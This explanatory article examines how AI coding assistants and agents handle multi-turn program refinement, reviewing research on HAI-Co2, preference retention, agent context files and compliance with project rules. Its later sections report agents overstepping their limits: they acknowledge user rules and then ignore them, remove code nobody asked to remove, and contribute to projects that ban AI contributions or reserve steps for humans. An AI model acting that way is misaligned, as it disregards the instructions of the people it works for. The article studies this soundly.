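# Why single-model AI assistants struggle to refine complex code with a human over many turns

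## What does it take to refine a program with a chat assistant?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a few characters at a time. Companies train these models on huge collections of writing and source code, and programmers now use them to write software, often through conversation. A person describes a program in ordinary language, the assistant writes it, and the person tries it out and asks for changes.

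The changes are the difficult part. People seldom know at the start everything they want from a program. They find out by using a first version, then add rules, withdraw others and ask for corrections. *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models were unreliable partners in this kind of work, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as its example. Models have improved a great deal since. Whether the criticism still holds depends on what a person needs from an assistant over many rounds of changes, and on what the assistant has to work with.

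### An expense tracker

Suppose someone wants a Python program that tracks household spending, and the assistant builds it in four files. A parser turns each line of a bank statement into a record with three fields, `date`, `category` and `amount`. A storage module saves the records to disk and loads them. A report module adds up a month's spending by category and writes the totals to a file. The fourth file holds *tests*, short pieces of code that run the other three on inputs with known answers and signal an error when a result is wrong.

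The *artifact* is the program being built, which here means all four files together. They are harder to change than four independent documents because they depend on one another. For example, the report module can find a record's `amount` only if the parser stored it under exactly that name.

A *specification* states what the program must do, for example "write the monthly report as a CSV file" (a plain-text table with commas between the columns). A *preference* states which of the programs that meet the specification the user would rather have. "No new libraries" is a preference. A library is a package of ready-made code from someone else, and some programmers are reluctant to add one because they must then install, update and trust it. Two trackers could write identical reports even if only one avoids new libraries, so ordinary tests, which compare outputs, would not detect the difference.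 Specifications and preferences both stay in force until the user replaces or withdraws them. Those in force at a given moment are the *active requirements*.

A *diff* lists the lines that an edit removed and added, and programmers commonly read it to check a change. A *regression* occurs when an edit breaks behaviour that worked before.

### What the model has to go on

A *turn* is one user message and everything the assistant does in reply. The model retains nothing from earlier turns. *Using the Messages API*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every request. The request for turn three contains the user's first message, the first reply, the second message, the second reply and the new message, in that order. The model produces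 its answer from that text. Developers can even write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, and the model will continue from replies it did not produce.

OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to process it again. OpenAI charges for all the earlier text as input at every turn, even when its own server supplies it.

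A model's *context window* is the maximum amount of text it can take into account in one request, including its own output. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic lists windows of 200,000 and one million tokens for its coding product. Several turns of work on a small expense tracker would fill only a fraction of either, so the whole history would be available to the model.

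A chat transcript contains the whole conversation, but it doesn't keep a separate record of what the user and the assistant agreed. Suppose the user asks for CSV reports in turn one, then in turn four asks for JSON (another text format) instead. The transcript now contains both requests and the code written for each, and the older request isn't marked as replaced. If the user has also corrected a line in a text editor, neither version of the report module matches the real file. A careful human contractor might keep a list of requirements and cross out the ones that no longer apply. A plain chat assistant has only the transcript, so at every turn the model must work out again which requirements are active and which version of the code is current.

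### Four requests, four demands

The user of the expense tracker makes four requests during the conversation, and each places a different demand on the assistant. These demands are drawn from Dutta and colleagues.

The assistant has to *keep preferences*, which may not matter until much later. The user writes "No new libraries" in the first message. Eight turns later, the bank changes the way it prints dates, and the parser breaks. Python's standard library, which comes with the language, can read the new format in a few lines, while a popular outside library can do it in one. The assistant succeeds if it writes the few lines without a reminder from the user. It fails if it adds the outside library. The parser then works again and all tests pass, but the user discovers the breach when the program fails to start on another computer. The request to fix the parser didn't mention libraries, so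 the assistant had to connect it with a sentence from the beginning of the conversation.

The switch from CSV to JSON is a *changed specification*, which the assistant must adapt to. Suppose the user had originally asked for CSV reports with categories in alphabetical order and amounts to two decimal places. The user has changed only the format, so the requirements for order and decimals still apply. A successful assistant switches to JSON, keeps the ordering and the decimals, and updates the tests that expected CSV. An assistant may fail by keeping too much of the old specification, for instance by leaving CSV as the default and adding JSON as an option, or by writing CSV again when the user later asks for a yearly report. It may also discard too much and lose the alphabetical order when it changes the format.

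Then the user notices that the total for March 2026 includes the spending of March 2025, and asks for a fix. One line is at fault, because it compares the month and ignores the year. The diff of a good answer looks like this, with the old line marked by a minus sign and the new line by a plus sign:

```diff
 def month_total(records, year, month):
     return sum(r["amount"] for r in records
-               if r["date"].month == month)
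+               if (r["date"].year, r["date"].month) == (year, month))
```

Refining a program requires the assistant to *edit precisely*. An assistant that changes more code than a correct answer needs is *over-editing*. It may well fix the bug, but it also rewrites the function in another style, renames its variables and tidies the rest of the file, so the diff grows from one changed line to forty. The user then has to read forty lines instead of one, and any of the other thirty-nine may contain a regression, such as a total that now rounds differently.

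Finally, the user decides that `amount` is a poor name and asks to change it to `cost`. All four files use the field, so the demand is to *edit completely*. Suppose the assistant changes the parser, the report module and the tests but overlooks the storage module. The storage module still looks for `amount` in every record, but the records now have `cost` instead. If the tests give records directly to the report module without saving any to disk, every test passes, but the program crashes the first time the user saves an expense.

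Precision and completeness can be written as fractions. Let *R* be the set of changes that a request requires and *M* the set of changes that the assistant makes. Then

precision of modification = |*M* ∩ *R*| / |*M*|

completeness of modification = |*M* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

where the bars count the members of a set and *M* ∩ *R* is the set of changes that were both required and made. If the old name occurs in fourteen places, and the assistant changes twelve of them plus three lines that have nothing to do with the name, its precision is 12/15, or 80%, and its completeness 12/14, or about 86%.

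A program with 86% of a rename done may not run at all, so these numbers don't measure how well the program works. *R* is also not always clear. Files that the tracker saved before the rename still use the old field name, and a request to rename the field may or may not include converting them. The user has probably not thought about this, so the best reply might be a question. The two measures also conflict to some extent, because an assistant that changes as little as possible will tend to miss required changes, while one that changes everything related will tend to make changes that nobody wanted.

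### What a coding agent adds

In a plain chat, the user copies the code out of the window, runs it, and pastes any error message back in. A *coding agent* does this work for the user. It is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and executing commands. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the loop and controls what text the model receives.

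Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's message. The model returns either a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as "show the contents of this file". After each tool call, the harness appends the result to the text and queries the model again. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. For the March bug, the agent might open the report module, change the line, run the tests, see one fail, correct the edit, run the tests again and report back.

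Bolin gives an example of refinement. A user who asked for an architecture diagram in a project's introductory file replies to the result, "That's not bad, but the diagram is missing the bike shed." The harness appends this reply to everything that came before and starts the loop again. So the agent, like the chat assistant, works from a growing transcript.

The tools help with all four demands. The program is now stored in files on disk, so there is one current version, which the agent can read before editing. To rename `amount`, it can search all four files for the word instead of relying on the copies in the conversation. Tests can reveal regressions while the agent is still working, although they won't catch the storage crash if no test saves a record. The user can also return to an earlier version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, takes a snapshot of each file before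 editing it.

Files on disk show which version of the program is current, but not which requirements still apply. An agent could record requirements in several places, but none of them is by itself a maintained list.

Codex has a tool the model uses to update a plan of its task, but the plan lists steps, so a rule like "no new libraries" doesn't fit in it. A user can also put the rule in an *agent context file*, a file of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads at the start of a session. This is probably the best place for it, but Anthropic describes the contents of these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. If two instructions contradict each other, as when a user writes "reports are CSV" in the file and later asks for JSON in conversation, the model "may pick one arbitrarily". Anthropic advises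 users to review the files periodically and remove outdated instructions. Claude Code can check them for conflicts, but only when asked. It also saves its own notes from the user's corrections, and these enter the conversation as context too.

Rules that the user states only in conversation are at greater risk of being lost. When the transcript approaches the limit of the context window, the harness *compacts* it, replacing it with a shorter version. In Claude Code, this version is a summary that keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. After compaction, the harness rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, but this doesn't restore a preference from the first message that nobody wrote down.

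Unless the conversation is compacted, old instructions tend to stay in the text beside their replacements. Bolin explains that when a setting changes mid-conversation, such as the agent's working folder, Codex where possible adds a new message rather than editing the earlier one. Leaving the earlier text unchanged lets the provider reuse computation from the previous request, which makes long conversations much cheaper.

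Some rules can be enforced without relying on the model. In Claude Code, a *hook* is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. The owner of the expense tracker could write a hook that blocks package installation, which would enforce "no new libraries" in most cases even if the model lost track of the rule. Hooks only work for rules that a script can check, which excludes "keep the code easy to read". They also need rewriting when a requirement changes, for example if the user switches reports from CSV to JSON.

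### One model or several

An assistant is *monolithic* if one language model handles the whole task in one conversation, with no separate component that stores the specification, the user's preferences or the program's design. The term refers to how the assistant is built, not how capable its model is. GPT-4 Turbo in a plain chat window was monolithic, but many products of 2026 fit the description less well.

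Chat products now have memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved notes and connected files, but it does not retain every detail and selects what seems relevant to each reply. A user therefore can't be sure that their dislike of new libraries will carry over into next month's conversation.

Coding agents can also give part of a job to a *subagent*, a further run of a model that has its own instructions and context window and returns a result. Codex includes subagents for exploring code and for carrying out changes, although as of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, it started them only when the user asked. Claude Code delegates on its own initiative, and did so at least once in 48% of the Claude Code sessions collected from open-source developers in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). But Anthropic notes that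 two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, one for exploring code and one for planning, start without the project's CLAUDE.md files. A rule that the user wrote there will reach them only if the main agent passes it on.

A harness that an engineer at Anthropic built for long programming jobs is even further from the monolithic design. In its first version, a planner turned a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification, a generator wrote the program one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running result and graded it. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator used files to agree on what would count as "done"; for the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. A plain chat lacks this kind of stored specification, and someone had to design it into the harness. However, the harness was meant to build whole applications without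 human intervention, so it did not need to handle a user who asks for CSV and later prefers JSON.

Whether an assistant is monolithic is therefore a matter of degree. If a coding agent sends a subagent to search the files but the user's requirements exist only as messages in the main conversation, the agent is still close to monolithic for the purposes of refinement, no matter how many models it runs. It becomes less monolithic the more a component outside the conversation stores the active requirements and updates them when the user changes them.

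## Where did the claim come from, and how good was its first evidence?

Dutta and colleagues first posted their criticism of monolithic assistants in August 2024, and a revised version appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in 2025. It is a position paper that mainly argues for a direction of research. Its own evidence is limited to a few examples of failure and a comparison judged by 14 doctoral students. All of this evidence concerns one version of GPT-4 Turbo, `gpt-4-1106-preview`, which OpenAI released in November 2023.

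The argument starts from the idea that users haven't fully worked out their goal when they begin. Dutta and colleagues borrow this idea from multi-criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research which assumes that a decision maker's preferences "do not pre-exist" in the mind and take shape during the process. The person and the assistant therefore have to construct both the program and its objective together.

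Dutta and colleagues limit their claim by setting aside simple problems, and hard ones with a complete specification that a machine can check, such as winning at chess. They accept that AI may solve these alone. A model that writes a difficult program from a full specification is therefore not a counterexample, because nobody changed their mind along the way. The paper also assumes that AI systems could not yet solve complex expert problems on their own. This second premise depends on how capable the models are, so it was always likely to become outdated sooner than the point about unfinished goals.

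### What GPT-4 Turbo got wrong

In one example, a programmer told GPT-4 Turbo to write a complete Python program and specified the modules it should contain. The model left parts out. After repeated prompting, which also produced partial snippets, it wrote a complete program, but the program was faulty.

A sample session that the researchers put online suggests a mundane cause for some of the missing code, a cap on the length of replies. The first program stopped at line 55, halfway through an expression, and a later one broke off in the middle of a line that created an input field. A cap can't explain all the missing code, though. When the user complained that parts of the code were incomplete, the model's next reply replaced the bodies of two functions with comments reading "same as before".

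In another example, about debugging, the programmer asked for a change to one feature, and the model also made an unrelated, faulty change to another. Dutta and colleagues blame the lack of a "persistent object representation", a stored description of the program that survives from one turn to the next. They may be right, but the example can't confirm it, because they didn't give the same request to a model that had such a description.

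In the remaining example, the programmer rewrote part of the code by hand, replacing fixed assumptions with general variables. A human colleague might have noticed the pattern and followed it elsewhere. In the expense tracker, for instance, a user who replaced a fixed folder name in the parser with a setting would probably want the storage module to use that setting too. GPT-4 Turbo received the edited code as more text in the conversation, and had no means of marking the edit as the user's work or extracting a preference from it.

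These examples show that the failures could happen, but not how often, because Dutta and colleagues don't report the number of attempts. They base their general claim on earlier studies that found language models weak at following several constraints at once and at handling modular code.

### The proposed alternative

Dutta and colleagues call their framework HAI-Co2, short for Human–AI Co-Construction. It treats programming as a search through possible solutions at several levels of detail. Their demonstration used a program that simulates a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, and it had three levels:

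- *X*₀ is the set of specifications in ordinary language. One of them might list a physics engine, a display and a form for entering the starting angles.
- *X*₁ is the set of designs in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation for the parts of a program and the connections between them.
- *X*₂ is the set of Python programs.

Two functions connect the levels. The function *f*₂ takes a program to the design it implements, and *f*₁ takes a design to the specification it satisfies. Both discard detail. Both are also *surjective*, which means that every specification has at least one design and every design at least one program. Building software runs in the opposite direction, from less detail to more, and Dutta and colleagues call this step a *refinement*. For a design *d*, the possible refinements are

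*f*₂⁻¹(*d*) = { *x* ∈ *X*₂ : *f*₂(*x*) = *d* },

that is, all the programs that implement *d*. There are usually a great many of them. They may use different numerical methods or draw the pendulum differently, and the design doesn't determine which one the user would like best.

To choose among them, the framework assumes a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to candidates the user prefers. The function is *latent*, meaning nobody can observe it directly, so the assistant has to estimate it from the user's choices, comments and edits. It also changes during the work. If *u*ₜ is the utility at turn *t*, a program that prompts for its settings in a text terminal may score well under *u*₂ but badly under *u*₅ because the user has since decided they want a window with input fields. The assistant then has to revise its estimate and search again from the current program.

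The levels should reduce the work such a change takes. A request for a window changes one item in the specification and the matching part of the design, so the physics engine can stay as it was.

### The double pendulum, step by step

The demonstration used GPT-4 Turbo for every component, with a different prompt for each job. The user began with a vague request for a double-pendulum simulator. A specification module answered with two candidate specifications, generated at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes the output more random, so that they would differ. The user could pick one, ask for changes or edit the text directly, and in the sample session for HAI-Co2 replied with only the letter B.

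A *preference decoder* then turned the user's actions into a written list of preferences. From that single letter, it inferred eight preferences, including one for technical terminology. When the user later wrote "I would want a GUI instead of a CLI" (a graphical window instead of typed commands), it produced another eight, including real-time feedback and sliders, which the user had not mentioned. Such a list can store wrong guesses alongside real instructions, and the user has to read it to find them.

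Next, a UML module generated several designs from the chosen specification. Building every design and asking the user to try them all would have been too much work, so the system ran a knockout tournament. A copy of GPT-4 Turbo compared the designs in pairs using the decoded preferences, and the winners advanced until two were left. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of designs, although the number of rounds grows only logarithmically. Narrowing eight designs to two, for example, takes six comparisons over two rounds.

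A code module translated both finalists into Python. The user ran the programs, chose one and reported any errors or new requests. These reports and a summary of the tournament went into the next iteration.

In the sample session, the user preferred the first program, but it crashed. Its main module called `set_initial_conditions`, a function the physics engine did not have. A design level is supposed to prevent this kind of mismatch between parts. The assistant added the function. The user then complained that the motion looked "synthetic" and suggested rewriting the equations. The assistant revised only the physics engine, which is how the framework is meant to work.

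The request for a window went less well. The assistant left the physics engine alone but called the configuration module "no longer necessary". That module, which loaded and saved settings, was part of the specification the user had chosen, and the user had not asked to remove it. The session ends with that reply, so it is unclear whether the window worked.

The demonstration also lacked much of the full framework. Dutta and colleagues had not built a search policy, a task-specific utility function, or a measure of how close two candidates are. They also list extracting preferences from actual human participation as missing, although the decoder imitates it. They write that the example "does not claim scientific rigor on its own" and that they did not intend it as a systematic evaluation.

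### The comparison

Dutta and colleagues produced several sessions with HAI-Co2 and several with plain GPT-4 Turbo, all on the double pendulum, varying the initial preferences and the changes of mind. Fourteen doctoral students in natural language processing each read one session from each system and chose the better assistant on five questions. The last column gives the result of a two-sided sign test, the probability of a split at least this uneven if every student had tossed a coin.

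| Question | Chose HAI-Co2 | Chose GPT-4 Turbo | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporated initial preferences | 12 | 2 | *p* ≈ 0.013 |
| Adapted to changed preferences | 11 | 3 | *p* ≈ 0.057 |
| Precision of modification | 11 | 3 | *p* ≈ 0.057 |
| Completeness of modification | 11 | 3 | *p* ≈ 0.057 |
| More suitable overall | 12 | 2 | *p* ≈ 0.013 |

HAI-Co2 is ahead in every row, but only the results for initial preferences and overall suitability are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The three that bear most directly on refinement (adapting, editing precisely and editing completely) narrowly miss it. Running five tests also makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by five to give 0.01, and no result meets that. The correction is too strict when the answers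 overlap heavily, as they do here, so these results don't show that the students had no real preference. With 14 people, the size of that preference is very uncertain. For a 12 to 2 split, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would prefer HAI-Co2 runs from about 57% to 98%.

The published individual responses raise another problem. Nine of the 14 students chose the same assistant on all five questions (HAI-Co2 for eight of them, GPT-4 Turbo for one). If the students had answered each question independently, with the same vote totals, about five would be expected to do this. The better assistant in a session may really have been better at everything, but the students may also have formed one overall impression and repeated it five times. In that case, the five results in the table are closer to one. One student voted for GPT-4 Turbo on precision while explaining that the two assistants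 were equally precise.

The order of presentation may also have affected the results. The published totals match the individual responses only if HAI-Co2 was "Assistant 1" for every student. The names were neutral, but a tendency to favour the first assistant would have helped HAI-Co2 each time. HAI-Co2's sample session also showed its diagrams and preference lists, which made it easy to recognise as the more elaborate system. One student guessed that it was a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1-preview.

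The study used only one program, and adding more students would not have fixed that. The sign test gives some evidence about whether other readers would agree about these sessions, but none about whether HAI-Co2 would do as well on an expense tracker, or even on the double pendulum with another user. At least two students' comments describe events from the same HAI-Co2 session, so their votes partly reflect one run of a random process.

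Reading a session also differs from taking part in one. A participant knows what they wanted and can tell when the assistant has misunderstood, whereas a reader has to infer this from the messages. A participant also has to do the work of each exchange. With HAI-Co2, the user had to compare two long specifications and then two long programs, and one reader who preferred it still disliked the "massive block of choices in the beginning". But the sample session with plain GPT-4 Turbo took 15 user messages, most of them about errors or missing code, while the one with HAI-Co2 took five. Several students cited fewer errors or steps as a reason for their choice.

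### What caused the difference?

The comparison's best feature is that both systems used GPT-4 Turbo, so the result must come from how the researchers used the model. Dutta and colleagues attribute the advantage to HAI-Co2's structure, especially the UML step, which forces the code module to produce separate components that the user can change one at a time.

Besides adding structure, HAI-Co2 queried the model many more times for each request and let the user choose between two candidates. That choice alone can help a lot. If each attempt at a program works half the time, independently of the other, at least one of two attempts works 75% of the time. A plain chat that offered two programs at each step would get the same benefit without UML or a preference list.

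The program that HAI-Co2 delivered in the sample session had at least 301 lines, while the plain model's first attempt broke off at line 55. If a cap on reply length caused that break, some of the students were comparing that setting as well as the designs. The researchers also produced the sessions themselves, and the user did not give both assistants equal help. In the HAI-Co2 session, the user pointed to the physics engine as the likely source of the odd motion. In the other session, the animation was empty, and the user mostly asked the assistant to debug it.

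A fairer test would have given plain GPT-4 Turbo the same number of calls and choices, then added the specification, the design and the preference list one at a time to show which of them mattered. The comparison shows only that, on one small program, most readers preferred a multi-step system built on GPT-4 Turbo to the same model in an ordinary chat.

It also left out one of the three complaints, because none of the five questions covered whether an assistant had learned from the user's own edits. Some of the sessions included such edits, but the students' votes don't isolate their effect.

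### What early adopters reported

Professional developers had described a similar pattern before GPT-4 Turbo existed. Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues interviewed 16 of them between March and July 2023 for *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025). Fourteen used OpenAI's GPT models, and the others used GitHub Copilot or Google's Bard. Although the paper was published in 2025, these tools are older than the ones in Dutta and colleagues' examples.

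The developers Tabarsi and colleagues interviewed found the assistants useful for debugging and for small, routine jobs such as writing tests and documentation. The assistants struggled with complex or novel code and sometimes produced over-engineered solutions. Developers reviewed the output by hand before using it. All of them had taken up the tools early and used them for at least two months, so the group probably leaned towards enthusiasts. The interviews recorded what developers remembered and did not measure how often an assistant succeeded.

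These developers got their best results when they gave the assistant a well-defined problem that they had already broken into parts. They kept the specification and the overall design in their heads and gave the model one piece at a time, doing by hand much of what HAI-Co2 was meant to build into the software.

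## Do assistants keep to preferences a user has already stated?

The developers Tabarsi and colleagues interviewed kept track of their requirements themselves. For an assistant to do this for them, the preference has to be in the text the model receives, and the model has to follow it. In the expense tracker, "no new libraries" might be lost in compaction, or the assistant might add a date library even though the instruction is still in that text. Both look like forgetting to the user, but a better memory would prevent only the first.

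### Having a rule and following it

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Better at Working With You*, tried to separate the two problems. They took about two months of one AI researcher's work with coding agents, in 32 transcripts of roughly a million tokens each, and found 142 occasions on which the researcher had corrected an agent for breaking a preference. From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its debugging files before finishing. They left the preference out of the task description and varied what else the agent received. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gives these averages over six models:

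| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 of the user's rules | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus automatic checks during the work | 70.1% |

Giving agents the rules clearly helps. But agents given every rule still failed nearly half the checks, and removing the irrelevant rules made no difference, so the length of the list probably wasn't what distracted them. Often an agent acknowledged the rule or repeated it in its plan, then concentrated on the coding task and didn't follow it. Mem0's result combines this problem with retrieval errors, because a memory system can also retrieve the wrong note.

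These figures probably understate how well agents keep to preferences in general. Every task came from an occasion when an agent had already broken the preference, and Zhou and colleagues kept only preferences that came up at least twice, so any preference that agents always respected was left out. The sample is also small, with 29 checks that all reflect one person's habits. The rise from 54.0% to 70.1% amounts to between four and five more checks satisfied per model.

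The comparison has another weakness, similar to the one in Dutta and colleagues' test of HAI-Co2. Agents that failed an automatic check could try again, up to three times per task, while the agents with plain rules could not retry. A useful control would have told those agents to reread the rules and revise their work the same number of times. Without it, the result shows that rules with checks and retries work better than rules alone, but not how much of the improvement came from the precise checks.

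### From a correction to a check

TellOnce, the system in the last row, is called TRACE in the first version of the paper. It uses a language model to decide whether each user message contains a lasting correction. Suppose the owner of the expense tracker writes, "You added a library again. Stick to the standard one." TellOnce looks at what the agent did and extracts a rule with a *scope*, the conditions under which the rule applies. The scope might be Python code in this project. Without a scope, TellOnce could apply the rule to another project where the user is happy to install libraries.

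Next, the system compares the new rule with those it already holds. A correction may repeat an old rule, narrow it, contradict it or contain several rules at once. If the correction contradicts an old rule, the system moves the old rule to an archive. The system thus maintains a list of active requirements.

TellOnce then tries to turn the rule into a hook-like check that runs before a command, after a file change or before the final reply. For the library rule, the check could look for installation commands and imports from outside the standard library. If the check fails, the harness can block the command or send the agent back with an explanation.

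A check may enforce something different from the rule it came from. In an example from the first version, the user had complained about leftover log files, and the rule required the agent to clean them up at the end of a sub-project. The compiled check instead blocked any command containing a file name that ended in an underscore and at least three digits, followed by `.md`, `.log` or `.txt`. An agent could create `debug.log` and leave it behind without triggering the check. The check would also block `cat summary_2026.txt`, which only displays a file.

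The October 2026 revision tests each check before using it. The system writes three to nine cases with expected answers, and a separate model call judges them without seeing the answers. If its judgments differ from the expected answers, the system revises the check, and if it can't produce a reliable one, it keeps the rule as ordinary advice. In a trial with 31 clearly specified rules, the harness could not observe enough to judge 19 reliably, and the system correctly wrote no checks for them. Of the other 12, eight received a check that passed all its cases. The remaining 23 rules would have reached the agent only as text, if at all. Agents in that condition failed nearly half the checks in the diagnostic.

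A long list of rules also makes availability a problem again, because the system has to choose which rules apply to each task. It selected 93.3% of the applicable rules when the list had 47 rules and 80.0% when it had 497.

For the first version, Zhou and colleagues also ran end-to-end tests with four Claude and GPT models. A language model played the user and corrected the agents during training tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and tested the agents on new tasks. On ClawArena, a set of multi-round coding-agent tasks, agents without memory broke the tested preference every time. With compiled rules, they broke it 37.6% of the time in new rounds of familiar scenarios and 2.0% of the time in unfamiliar ones. They completed about as many tasks as before.

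The rules probably appeared to work better in unfamiliar situations because the two groups of tasks tested different preferences, some of which were easier to check. On tasks adapted from MemoryArena, a benchmark for agent memory, the pattern was reversed, with violations in 60.5% of familiar tasks and 97.0% of unfamiliar ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the second figure to constraints that no stored rule covered. TellOnce learns from corrections, so it can't enforce a preference the user hasn't yet had reason to state.

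### Standing instructions in real projects

Many developers write their preferences in agent context files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents followed these files in 268 public projects. The study covered 621 versions of the files and 6,541 commits (sets of changes saved in a project's history) that agents made while one of those versions was in force.

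A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. The researchers kept the 6,552 that were explicit, asked for something concrete and left a trace in the changed files. "Run the linter before committing" fails the last condition because the files may look the same whether or not the agent ran the linter, a program that looks for style errors.

For each instruction, another model wrote ten scripts to judge whether a commit complied. It also invented ten pairs of commits, each with one that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. They obtained scripts for 4,123 instructions, but commits touched a relevant type of file for only 2,053 of them.

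On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. If this split is real, a developer who checks a few rules and finds that the agent followed them has learned little about whether it followed the others.

The split is partly due to many instructions having few applicable commits. Half had three or fewer, and the 540 with only one could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

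Faulty scripts are harder to rule out. When Voria and colleagues inspected 94 accepted scripts by hand, only 67 (71.3%) correctly tested the instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a file says "name tests after the module, for example `test_parser.py`", a faulty script might require that exact name, and the agent would seem never to follow the rule. Many scripts made the opposite mistake, reporting compliance whenever they found nothing to judge. The researchers filtered out commits that touched no relevant type of file, but a commit that changed an unrelated Python file could still count as obeying a rule about Python tests. Both mistakes push measured compliance towards the extremes, and testing more commits would not correct this.

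The scripts also received whole files from before and after each commit, without a list of the changed lines. Suppose the tracker's AGENTS.md requires a description at the top of every function, and the parser contains an old function without one. An agent that adds a function with a proper description to the parser may still fail the check because of the old function. Checking commits also misses any violation that the agent fixed before committing, after the user objected.

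Voria and colleagues also did not observe what the agents would have done without the instructions. If a file asks for four-space indentation and the agent would have used it anyway, the commit still counts as compliant. The 59.8% therefore does not measure how often instructions changed an agent's behaviour.

Vague wording can explain only some of the non-compliance. Before measuring compliance, the researchers removed the roughly 41% of candidate instructions that were not explicit or did not ask for a concrete action. Some instructions that can't be checked from a commit probably remained, because the model that classified them too often labeled such instructions as checkable.

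### Does the wording matter?

Researchers can distinguish compliance from what an agent would have done anyway by testing a rule that no agent would follow by accident. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main model in the study, complied in roughly 60% to 68% of functions under most settings.

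In 1,650 sessions, McMillan found no detectable effect from keeping context files short or putting important rules first, though developers are often advised to do both. Compliance was no higher with 25-line files than with 500-line files, and it was about the same whether a rule was at the top or the bottom. It was also about the same with a contradictory rule in a second file (64.1%) as without one (63.7%).

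The task affected compliance much more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a single button component but 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar, a job that involved about 17 functions. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis, and it was neither steady nor present in every task, so it needs a separate test. Still, an agent could follow a simple, unambiguous rule in one function but not in another in the same session. Voria and colleagues gave each commit a single verdict, which would hide this kind of partial compliance.

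In an experiment in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026), wording had a larger effect than length or position. The researchers used a similar marker comment in 86 Python tasks and worded the rule in four ways, all of which required the same comments in the same places. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every new or changed function had the comment.

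| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment …") | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify …") | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify … without …") | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Opus 5, the more capable of the two Claude models, was less sensitive to the wording. The conditional version did worse than both direct ones for every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied. The last two models have freely downloadable weights and ran in a different harness, so their low scores may be due to the harness, the models or the combination.

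Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each type. The prohibition may have done poorly because of its awkward double negative, "never … without", so the result is weak evidence about a plain prohibition such as "no new libraries". Developers can reasonably prefer a direct instruction to a conditional one, but for Opus 5 even the best wording failed in more than a fifth of sessions.

### Rules that tell an agent to stop

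A rule may require an agent only to add a comment, which takes almost no effort, or it may require the agent to leave a task undone. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the rules that open-source projects have written for contributions made with AI. Some require contributors to disclose the use of AI or run certain checks. Others reserve a step for a human or ban AI contributions.

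The researchers gave four coding agents 106 real issues from 49 projects and asked them to prepare fixes. The agents ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If an agent broke a rule, the researchers sent it one message in which they named the rule and asked it to correct its submission. The ranges below run from the least to the most compliant agent.

| What the rule required | Complied unaided | Complied after the message |
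|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | 0–33% |
| Make no AI contribution | 0% | 0–23% |

Without help, the agents failed to follow the rules partly because they had not seen them. In projects whose rule was not already in a file that the harness loads, the agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). When Yang and colleagues put the exact text of each rule in AGENTS.md, which the agents did receive, disclosure rose to between 60% and 77% for three of the four agents, but the share that ran the required checks barely changed. Given the text of a ban, GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs, and the other agents never declined.

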